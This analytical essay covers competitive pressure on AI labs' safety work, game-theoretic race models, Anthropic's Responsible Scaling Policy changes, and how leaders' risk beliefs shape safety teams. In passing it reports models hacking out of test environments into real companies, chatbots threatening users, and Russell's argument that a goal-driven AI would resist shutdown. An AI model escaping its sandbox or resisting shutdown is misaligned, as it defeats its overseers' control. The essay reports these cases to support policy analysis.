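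A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. Against this, its AI is less safe by *x* in the one case in *n* where it wins. Gain and loss balance at:

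*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a level of precaution that gives their AI a 50 percent chance of being safe. With five teams, that chance falls to 20 percent. If *μ* is 5 instead, five teams take full precautions, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

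The result changes when every team knows every capability. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*. At any higher level, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. In the two-team example the average lead is one third, so the winner's AI is safe 33 percent of the time instead of 50. This is why the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* makes the surprising claim that the danger increases as teams know more about capabilities.

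Fudenberg and Koh came to nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In the older model, each team chooses once, so a team that knows a rival is close learns only how much safety it must give up. In the newer one, firms keep watching each other and can speed up when a rival does. Labs that publish test results before each release look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but a lab that thinks the next AI model will decide the race is closer to the teams in the older model.

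Armstrong and colleagues did not measure any of the quantities in their model. They assumed that every bit of safety slows a team down, that one team wins outright, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, draws attention to the last assumption. A windfall clause is a promise to share extreme profits. In the model, such a promise would help by making a rival's win less bad for the losers, which lowers *e*.

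### The Chicago model

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

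When more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. At a lab, those resources would be chips, staff and time. A safety team could therefore lose influence because a new competitor entered the market, even if the lab's leaders had not changed their opinions.

In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms stays below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. When the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) asked why, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

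The same thing happens in the two-lab game if the labs can also stay out. At *L* = 800, two labs that test fully expect −30 each, so both would prefer that nobody built the model. But a lab that builds it alone expects 100 − 80 = 20. Once one lab is building, the other expects −80 if it stays out and −30 if it joins, so it does better by joining.

More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They make doom less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more likely when it is above. A chip shortage therefore doesn't always improve safety. The researchers also found that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer path, because its competitors then slow down too.

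Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that the model helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and invest billions at the same time. The model fits that behavior, but executives could also act this way because they don't believe their own warnings or because they want rules that hurt smaller rivals.

Whether more firms mean more danger depends heavily on how a model describes the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who push an unsafe activity toward an unknown threshold that threatens them all. In that model, the problem arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Nobody has measured whether this model fits AI labs better than one in which more firms increase the danger, so the models support the claim that rivalry can make labs cut safety much better than they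 support a claim about any particular number of labs.

In all of these models, safety work slows a lab down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that people often call this slowdown the "alignment tax." Some safety work holds a lab back much less than the name implies. For example, an AI model that stops cheating on coding tasks is safer and also sells better.

### When competition rewards safety

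If customers want well-tested models, a lab gains less by cutting its testing short. Suppose customer demand lowers the short tester's chance of winning the two-lab game from 0.8 to 0.6. Full testing is then stable once *L* exceeds 167, rather than 375, and is the better choice whatever the other lab does once *L* exceeds 250, rather than 1,500. If the short tester's chance falls below one half, short testing is never the better choice. But customers mostly punish problems they notice, such as wrong answers and leaked data. A hospital has little reason to choose its chatbot by how well the model refuses to help strangers make a weapon.

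Liability can do more than a shared loss of the same size, because it falls on the lab that caused the accident. At *L* = 200, if a court would make that lab pay a further sum, full testing becomes stable when the sum exceeds about 127, and is always a lab's better choice when it exceeds 325. This requires that a court can trace the accident to the model and that the lab has the money. Neither is likely after the worst accidents, which might also leave no court to hear the case.

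Labs also compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a responsible practice led new recruits to choose Anthropic, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he says, the other companies nearly always became much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it.

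This is one executive's account of his own company's appeal. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that his strategy works best for a lab in the lead, a position that speeds up the whole field. Recruits can reward only the practices they can see, so competition for them will probably encourage published research and public promises more than, say, an extra week of testing.

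### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google soon treated it as an emergency. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google had set up a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March and called it an experiment. In April the newspaper reported that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements.

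Haste had already hurt Google. In February, one of its advertisements showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The drop suggests that investors were punishing Google for responding clumsily to its rival as well as slowly, though the error was more a publicity problem than a failure of safety review.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and that Microsoft had since laid off the rest. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganization, an executive told staff that the company's top leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

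Between the two cuts, in February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. Nobody can tell whether a full ethics team would have prevented this. Microsoft was also laying off 10,000 people company-wide, but it kept its central Office of Responsible AI, and said in May that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, about a third of them full time. The cuts removed people who worked directly with product teams, but they don't show that Microsoft was spending less on safety overall.

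Google provides the better evidence that competition weakens review. Within weeks of a rival's product launch, Google responded by changing its review process. But these were mostly ethics reviews, where a mistake could embarrass the company without threatening many lives. Both skeptics of catastrophic risk and people who believe in it could have made the same choices.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

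Anthropic's leaders say that AI could be catastrophic, so their decisions are a better test of whether competition can change the plans of people who take the danger seriously. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't get the safeguards for a threshold ready in time.

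The escape clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund recount that the policy's second version widened the clause in October 2024. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

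Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026, citing a collective-action problem. Anthropic argued that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry.

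The same reasoning applies in the two-lab game when the rival tests briefly. By testing fully, Alder would give up 30 and lower the chance of an accident by only two percentage points. In the game, this justifies short testing as long as *L* is below 1,500. It doesn't justify being the first to shorten testing when *L* is between 375 and 1,500, because in that range a lab should test fully if its rival does.

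Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for changing its rules. In its announcement (2026), it reported that the old rules had worked for risks it could handle alone. They had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had activated the required safeguards in May 2025. But the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were out by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for later levels seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone.

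Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on these design flaws than on the lack of regulation, which he didn't consider news. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect a model against state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last for years. He also felt the old rule's perverse effect on testing, which he describes as "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," though he doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable judgments.

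### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Three commitments in Appendix A of the new policy depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take as many precautions as its lead allows.

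If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same strong argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. This is how a lab should act in the middle range of the two-lab game. But the condition is hard to meet, because a single careless or secretive competitor releases Anthropic from the commitment. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five can is 33 percent.

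The third commitment applies more widely. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless, whereas under the new policy it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time. In that situation, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place.

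Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026, it added in Version 3.1 that it might pause even when Appendix A didn't require it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current on December 2, 2026, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing where that would make its models safer. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November is a choice of this kind, so a lab can pause without having committed to do so.

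The new policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to report the miss but doesn't have to stop anything. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its weapons filters and comparing the system's results with those of Anthropic's public bug bounties. Karnofsky had predicted that achievable goals would motivate staff better than unreachable ones. This result supports his prediction, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

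### Critics and replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the objections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. In an earlier exchange, an Anthropic researcher rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

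Mowshowitz also objects that the old clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if someone else crossed a threshold first, while Anthropic is now willing to go first. He expects "the others are worse" to become an excuse for almost any risk, and he fears that other labs will be less willing to bear costs for safety. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The November pause might eventually meet that standard.

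Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that its commitment was binding. But he points out that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and he argues that a rigid promise about a fast-moving technology can commit a company to the wrong action. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how much policy and coordination there would be by now, and that the new commitments at least make its risks easier for outsiders to check. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted Anthropic held to account for having made the promise.

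Much of the dispute is about how competitors would respond to a lab that holds back. In the Chicago model, they slow down as well. Karnofsky strongly rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any lone pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a broken promise does little to damage cooperation, since those companies would not have cooperated anyway. If most competitors are in the middle range of the two-lab game, each needs to be confident that the others will be careful, and Anthropic's reversal has made that confidence harder to justify. Neither side has much evidence on this, and the labs' own statements are of limited use because a lab that intends to race has good reason to hide it.

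### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. The table compares their 2025 frameworks with Anthropic's old and new policies.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the lab may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
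| Anthropic, version 3 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors can show that they contain catastrophic risk | Must meet a higher standard, and delay if necessary |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a competitor has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor |
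| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No particular event | May make its adoption of the safeguards depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones |

OpenAI's clause sets the most specific limits on what the company may do. It requires proof that a triggering event has already happened, whereas Anthropic's old clause could apply when a competitor was only close to a threshold. Google's wording gives the company the most discretion because it sets no minimum and names no event that outsiders could check.

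But OpenAI's minimum level of protection depends on its least careful competitor. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a competitor releases a dangerous model with protection at 2. OpenAI could then lower its protection to 3 if this added little to the overall risk. The less protected the competitor's model is, the easier this condition is to meet, because anyone who wants to do harm can already use that model.

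Anthropic's current policy allows similar reasoning but attaches disclosure requirements. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other developers' models are already dangerous, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act. The report must also acknowledge any significant risks from Anthropic's own models, even if those models add little to the total risk.

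## How leaders' views on the size of catastrophic risk shape safety priorities

Leaders who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe can weaken a safety team even when no rival is close, because they set its purpose and budget. Some skeptics would cut safety work, while others would keep the team the same size and assign it different problems.

### Four kinds of skepticism

A leader may think that a catastrophe is improbable, that it is distant, that present harms matter more, or that early work can't help.

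The most direct reason to cut tests for help with weapons or loss of control is that catastrophe is improbable, but a leader must be very confident of that to justify the cut. In the worked example on testing, where each week of delay costs $1 million, some testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the flaw times the harm exceeds $6 million. If the harm would be $100 billion, a leader has to put the chance below about 1 in 17,000 to justify skipping the tests. A leader can also doubt that AI will end the world and still support ordinary safety work, as at the invented lab Dogwood. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, likewise distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

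A leader who thinks the danger is distant can skip release tests for it now and still fund some research. Money can't speed up every kind of research, so delaying it can leave too little time even if the savings grow. At a 7 percent annual return, $5 million saved today would pay for nearly $10 million of research in ten years. But if the danger is ten years away and the research takes eight years of steps that each depend on the last, the lab has to start within two years to finish in time.

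An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, argues that experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own field, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. This is a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but it gives little support for assuming that the danger will come late. A bad forecast can miss in either direction, and some people inside the labs now expect the danger within ten years.

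Leaders who put present harms first may change a safety team's work more than its size. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. He argues that AI is far more likely to cause mundane losses than extinction, and that "AI" is too vague a name for the hazard. If a lab with 40 safety staff agreed with him, it might move 15 of them from work on loss of control to work on fraud, self-harm and privacy. The headcount would stay the same, but influence would shift from alignment researchers to misuse and ethics staff.

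A less likely harm can have a higher expected cost. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, ten times as much as a certain loss of $1 billion. The weak point of this calculation is the probability, which is a guess, whereas a lab can count its fraud cases.

A leader can fully accept the danger and still believe that early work can't help. In the worked example, the best testing time falls to zero when the average time to find the flaw rises from six weeks to 30 weeks, even though the harm stays at $100 million. A leader with this view would probably close a group that studies how to control machines nobody has built, but might well keep the staff who measure what current models can do, to notice when useful work becomes possible.

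### Yann LeCun's reasons

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to found a company, is probably the best-known skeptic of catastrophic AI risk to have held a senior post at an AI lab. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity's existence was "complete B.S."

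Much of LeCun's case is that learning mainly by predicting text leaves language models without a grasp of the physical world, a lasting memory, or any real ability to reason and plan. He doesn't think making them larger will fix this, so he thinks human-level AI will need a different design, based on a model of how the world behaves. He expects machines to become smarter than people one day, but gradually, which he thinks will give engineers time to shape them.

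LeCun also rejects the assumption that a smart machine would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans and some other social animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive, and a machine that never evolved has no reason to have it. LeCun's proposed design would check each possible action against goals and guardrails that its builders had written in.

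In May 2024, a safety researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that somebody would first need a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the researcher to someone in 1925 demanding a way to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jet engines safe before they were invented, and engineers then made them safe through decades of refinement. He worries more that a handful of companies will control AI, which is one reason he favors openly published models.

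The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who debated LeCun in 2019, disputed the point about drives. He argued that a machine with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only incompetent engineers would leave out a penalty for doing harm along the way. They therefore disagree about whether engineers can reliably build in such penalties, and the events of 2026 support Russell's view. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, pointed out in September that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, "even though no one asked them to do this."

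These were language models, the kind that the labs build and sell, although LeCun could reply that he never thought them controllable. His low opinion of their reasoning also looks less credible now. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, on the equations for the motion of fluids. The comparison with jets holds only while engineers can learn from accidents, and nobody would be left to study an AI that had wiped out humanity.

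### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's reasons

In November 2026, three AI researchers who were starting a nonprofit research group questioned the usual safety priorities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that the world will change as fast, because people and organizations adapt slowly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out how to make the trials faster.

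They are similarly cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by automating AI research. They take the possibility seriously but argue that most measurements of it use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

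Kapoor and colleagues therefore regard alignment as one of several defenses. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't depend on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They want to make resilience central, meaning roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and they consider it the most neglected defense.

If a lab's leaders accepted the argument for building resilience, its safety team might spend less time on the behavior of one model and more on, for example, warning software makers about security holes that the model can find. The team wouldn't have to shrink. But much of the work of building resilience falls to hospitals, banks and governments, so the lab's leaders could also use the argument to leave the problem to others.

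Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a fuller case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that a system has to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusts it with important ones. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The argument about trust describes how a careful hospital buys software, but it fits the break-in at Hugging Face badly, since nobody there had trusted OpenAI's models with anything. Slow institutions are also a weak defense against attackers, who can try a new tool without a committee's approval, although that is arguably a reason to invest in resilience.

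### How doubt and cost-shifting produce the same behavior

A leader's doubts about the size of the harm, *H*, can shorten the best testing time, which the testing-time formula gives as *t* = *m* ln(*qH*/(*mD*)). At *D* = 1 and with the other inputs unchanged, a leader who puts *H* at 100 should test for 9.7 weeks. Each halving of *H* cuts that by 4.2 weeks. At *H* = 20 the best testing time is zero, because *qH*/(*mD*) = 1 and ln(1) = 0.

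Another leader may accept that *H* is 100 but run a company that would bear only a fifth of the harm. The rest would fall on people who never learn which model hurt them, or who can't afford to sue. If this leader counts only the company's losses, the formula uses 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the best testing time is again zero. A close rival can have the same effect by raising *D*.

| Leader | Harm the leader expects | Share the company bears | Cost of a week's delay | Best testing time |
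|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the danger and pays for all of it | 100 | All | 1 | 9.7 weeks |
| Doubts the danger | 20 | All | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts the danger and shifts most of the cost | 100 | One fifth | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts the danger but has a close rival | 100 | All | 5 | 0 |

Outsiders who see a lab skip its tests therefore can't tell what its leader believes. But as with Alder and Birch, what would change the lab's behavior depends on that belief. A law that made companies pay for all the harm they cause would move the cost-shifting leader from zero to 9.7 weeks of testing. It wouldn't change how long the doubter tests, because the doubter already expects to pay for all the harm.

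Skipping the tests saves the cost-shifting company about $5 million on average and adds about $19 million to the expected harm to everyone else. The imbalance is worse in a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion when it goes public. At that valuation, a disaster that did $100 trillion of damage would cost shareholders at most 2 percent of the total.

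### Five labs compared

If leaders' beliefs drove safety work, the labs whose leaders most fear catastrophe should do the most safety work. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI causes civilization to collapse at 10 to 25 percent in a June 2026 interview, summarized in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026). *On AI Doom*, a Substack essay, collects other leaders' statements, including Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance of human extinction and a grim joke Sam Altman made in 2015.

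| Lab | What its leaders have said | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, June 2026: a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational collapse | Dropped its pause commitment in February 2026; paused general release of new advanced models in November |
| OpenAI | Altman, 2015: AI will probably end the world, but there will be great companies first. September 2026: supports "pacing" AI development | Sharply cut testing times by April 2025, according to the Financial Times; slowed development in August 2026 |
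| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, July 2025: the risk is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible | Has had a safety framework since 2024; released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it |
| Meta | LeCun, October 2024: the existential threat is "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025: superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" | Broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023; published a safety framework in February 2025 |
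| xAI | Musk, February 2025: a 20 percent chance of annihilation | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report; had a very small safety team |

Musk and Amodei give similar figures, yet their labs differ about as much as any two in the table. One figure is for annihilation and the other is for the collapse of civilization, which is less severe. Neither man gave a date.

Five labs are too few to show whether leaders' beliefs affect how much safety work a lab does. Even if beliefs had no effect, the most worried leader would run the lab with the most safety work one time in five by chance. The labs also differ in many other ways. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which Amodei says fits better with safety because it avoids the consumer market's incentives to make addictive products. Google has an older and very profitable business to protect. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly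 over safety and hired people who shared their concerns, so its leaders' beliefs and its large safety staff may both come from how the company began.

### Meta after its best-known skeptic

LeCun's influence on Meta's safety work is easy to overstate, because he was a scientist and didn't run its products. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at the company. In 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible," but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks of superintelligence and careful about which models it published openly.

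Meta did safety work while LeCun was there. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. Weeks later it published free tools for filtering a chatbot's inputs and outputs and for testing whether a model writes insecure code. Its February 2025 framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the company couldn't reduce a critical risk. These priorities are roughly what one would expect from leaders who worry about misuse and doubt that AI will turn against people.

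But concern for present harms doesn't explain everything Meta did. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

Meta's change of AI leadership in 2025 is a small and inconclusive test of how much one leader's opinion matters. In June, the company put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work. Three months earlier he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which compares the dangers of advanced AI with those of nuclear weapons. If the top AI executive's opinions decided a lab's safety work, Meta's should have grown. Instead, that October the company cut staff who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks, and relied more on automation. But those reviews had little to do with catastrophe, and Wang didn't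 necessarily control them.

Staff may also disagree with their leaders. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, including senior researchers at Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

### Musk's fears and xAI's safety team

xAI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that fear of AI leads to safety work. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what AI might do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He incorporated xAI the same month.

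In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. Within days the company released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Marks called the release "reckless," and a researcher at OpenAI also objected. Both critics worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a report and a finished safety framework in August.

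The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. CNN had reported in January that three safety staff had left, while Grok was producing sexualized images of women and children for users of the social network X. A former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Former employees may have grievances, but the reports are consistent with each other and with the missing safety report. Other departures are weaker evidence. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions two xAI co-founders who quit within 24 hours in February, alongside researchers who had left other labs with warnings, but doesn't report that the co-founders left over safety.

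Competition may explain part of this, since xAI started years after its main rivals and had to catch up. Musk also has his own theory of AI safety. He has argued that an AI devoted above all to truth would want humanity to survive, and he regards much ordinary safety training as censorship that teaches a model to lie. A leader with that theory could sincerely believe in a 20 percent chance of annihilation and still see little use for a conventional safety team. Fear of AI strengthens such a team only if the leader also believes that the team's work reduces the danger.

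Musk may tolerate the risk more than most people would. At the launch of Grok 4, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Explaining his decision in seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. His account puts OpenAI closer to the invented lab Birch, which doubts the danger and races, and Anthropic closer to Alder, which believes in the danger and races anyway.

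According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and knew OpenAI much better. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that it might. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake.

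Two people still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that he believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) rightly points out that Hubinger's figure is a belief and not a measurement.

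Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he added. He wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible developers would otherwise get ahead.

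If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, leaders' skepticism is not what limits the safety teams at the labs he knows. His remark is hard to reconcile with Mills's report two months later that several employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be true if executives fear AI in general but underestimate the risks of the particular model they are working on. Employees could also mistake decisions driven by competition for a lack of concern. Marks gave no figures, and he presumably knows his own company best. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more of the unreleased models, or because they joined Anthropic early, when it mostly attracted people who were already worried.

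Amodei's response fits Marks's account. He broadly agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about what Anthropic should do. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested that the answer might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei's plan for pacing AI did not involve halting training.

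### Whether leaders mean what they say

AI lab leaders have reasons to exaggerate catastrophic risk. VandeHei and Allen note that critics argue OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate it to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them over smaller companies. Investors may well be drawn to a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world.

Leaders also have reasons to play down the risk. Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. In January, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism," by which he meant quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and criticized people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In September, he said in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, "We need to slow down." He may have changed his tone because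 of new evidence, such as that summer's break-ins, or because he judged that the public was now ready to hear the warning.

Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up its value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which makes his harsher judgment of that company's staff a little more credible. Amodei said in the June interview that holding back Mythos, a model that can carry out a complete cyberattack by itself, had cost Anthropic business. This is better evidence of concern than a percentage estimate of the risk, although the company may also have held the model back for fear of lawsuits or a government ban.

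Deutscher reports that the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar suggested another test. Azhar argued that if Anthropic sincerely believed in the risk, it would have to disclose it in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. But companies tend to list every danger their lawyers can think of, because investors can sue over an omission. Anthropic could easily list extinction without believing in the risk, so only leaving it out would reveal much about the company's beliefs.

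### What AI researchers think

Surveys of researchers help show how unusual a leader's opinion is. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 percent chance when the question specified loss of control over AI. The second figure should be lower, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be chance, but describing a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

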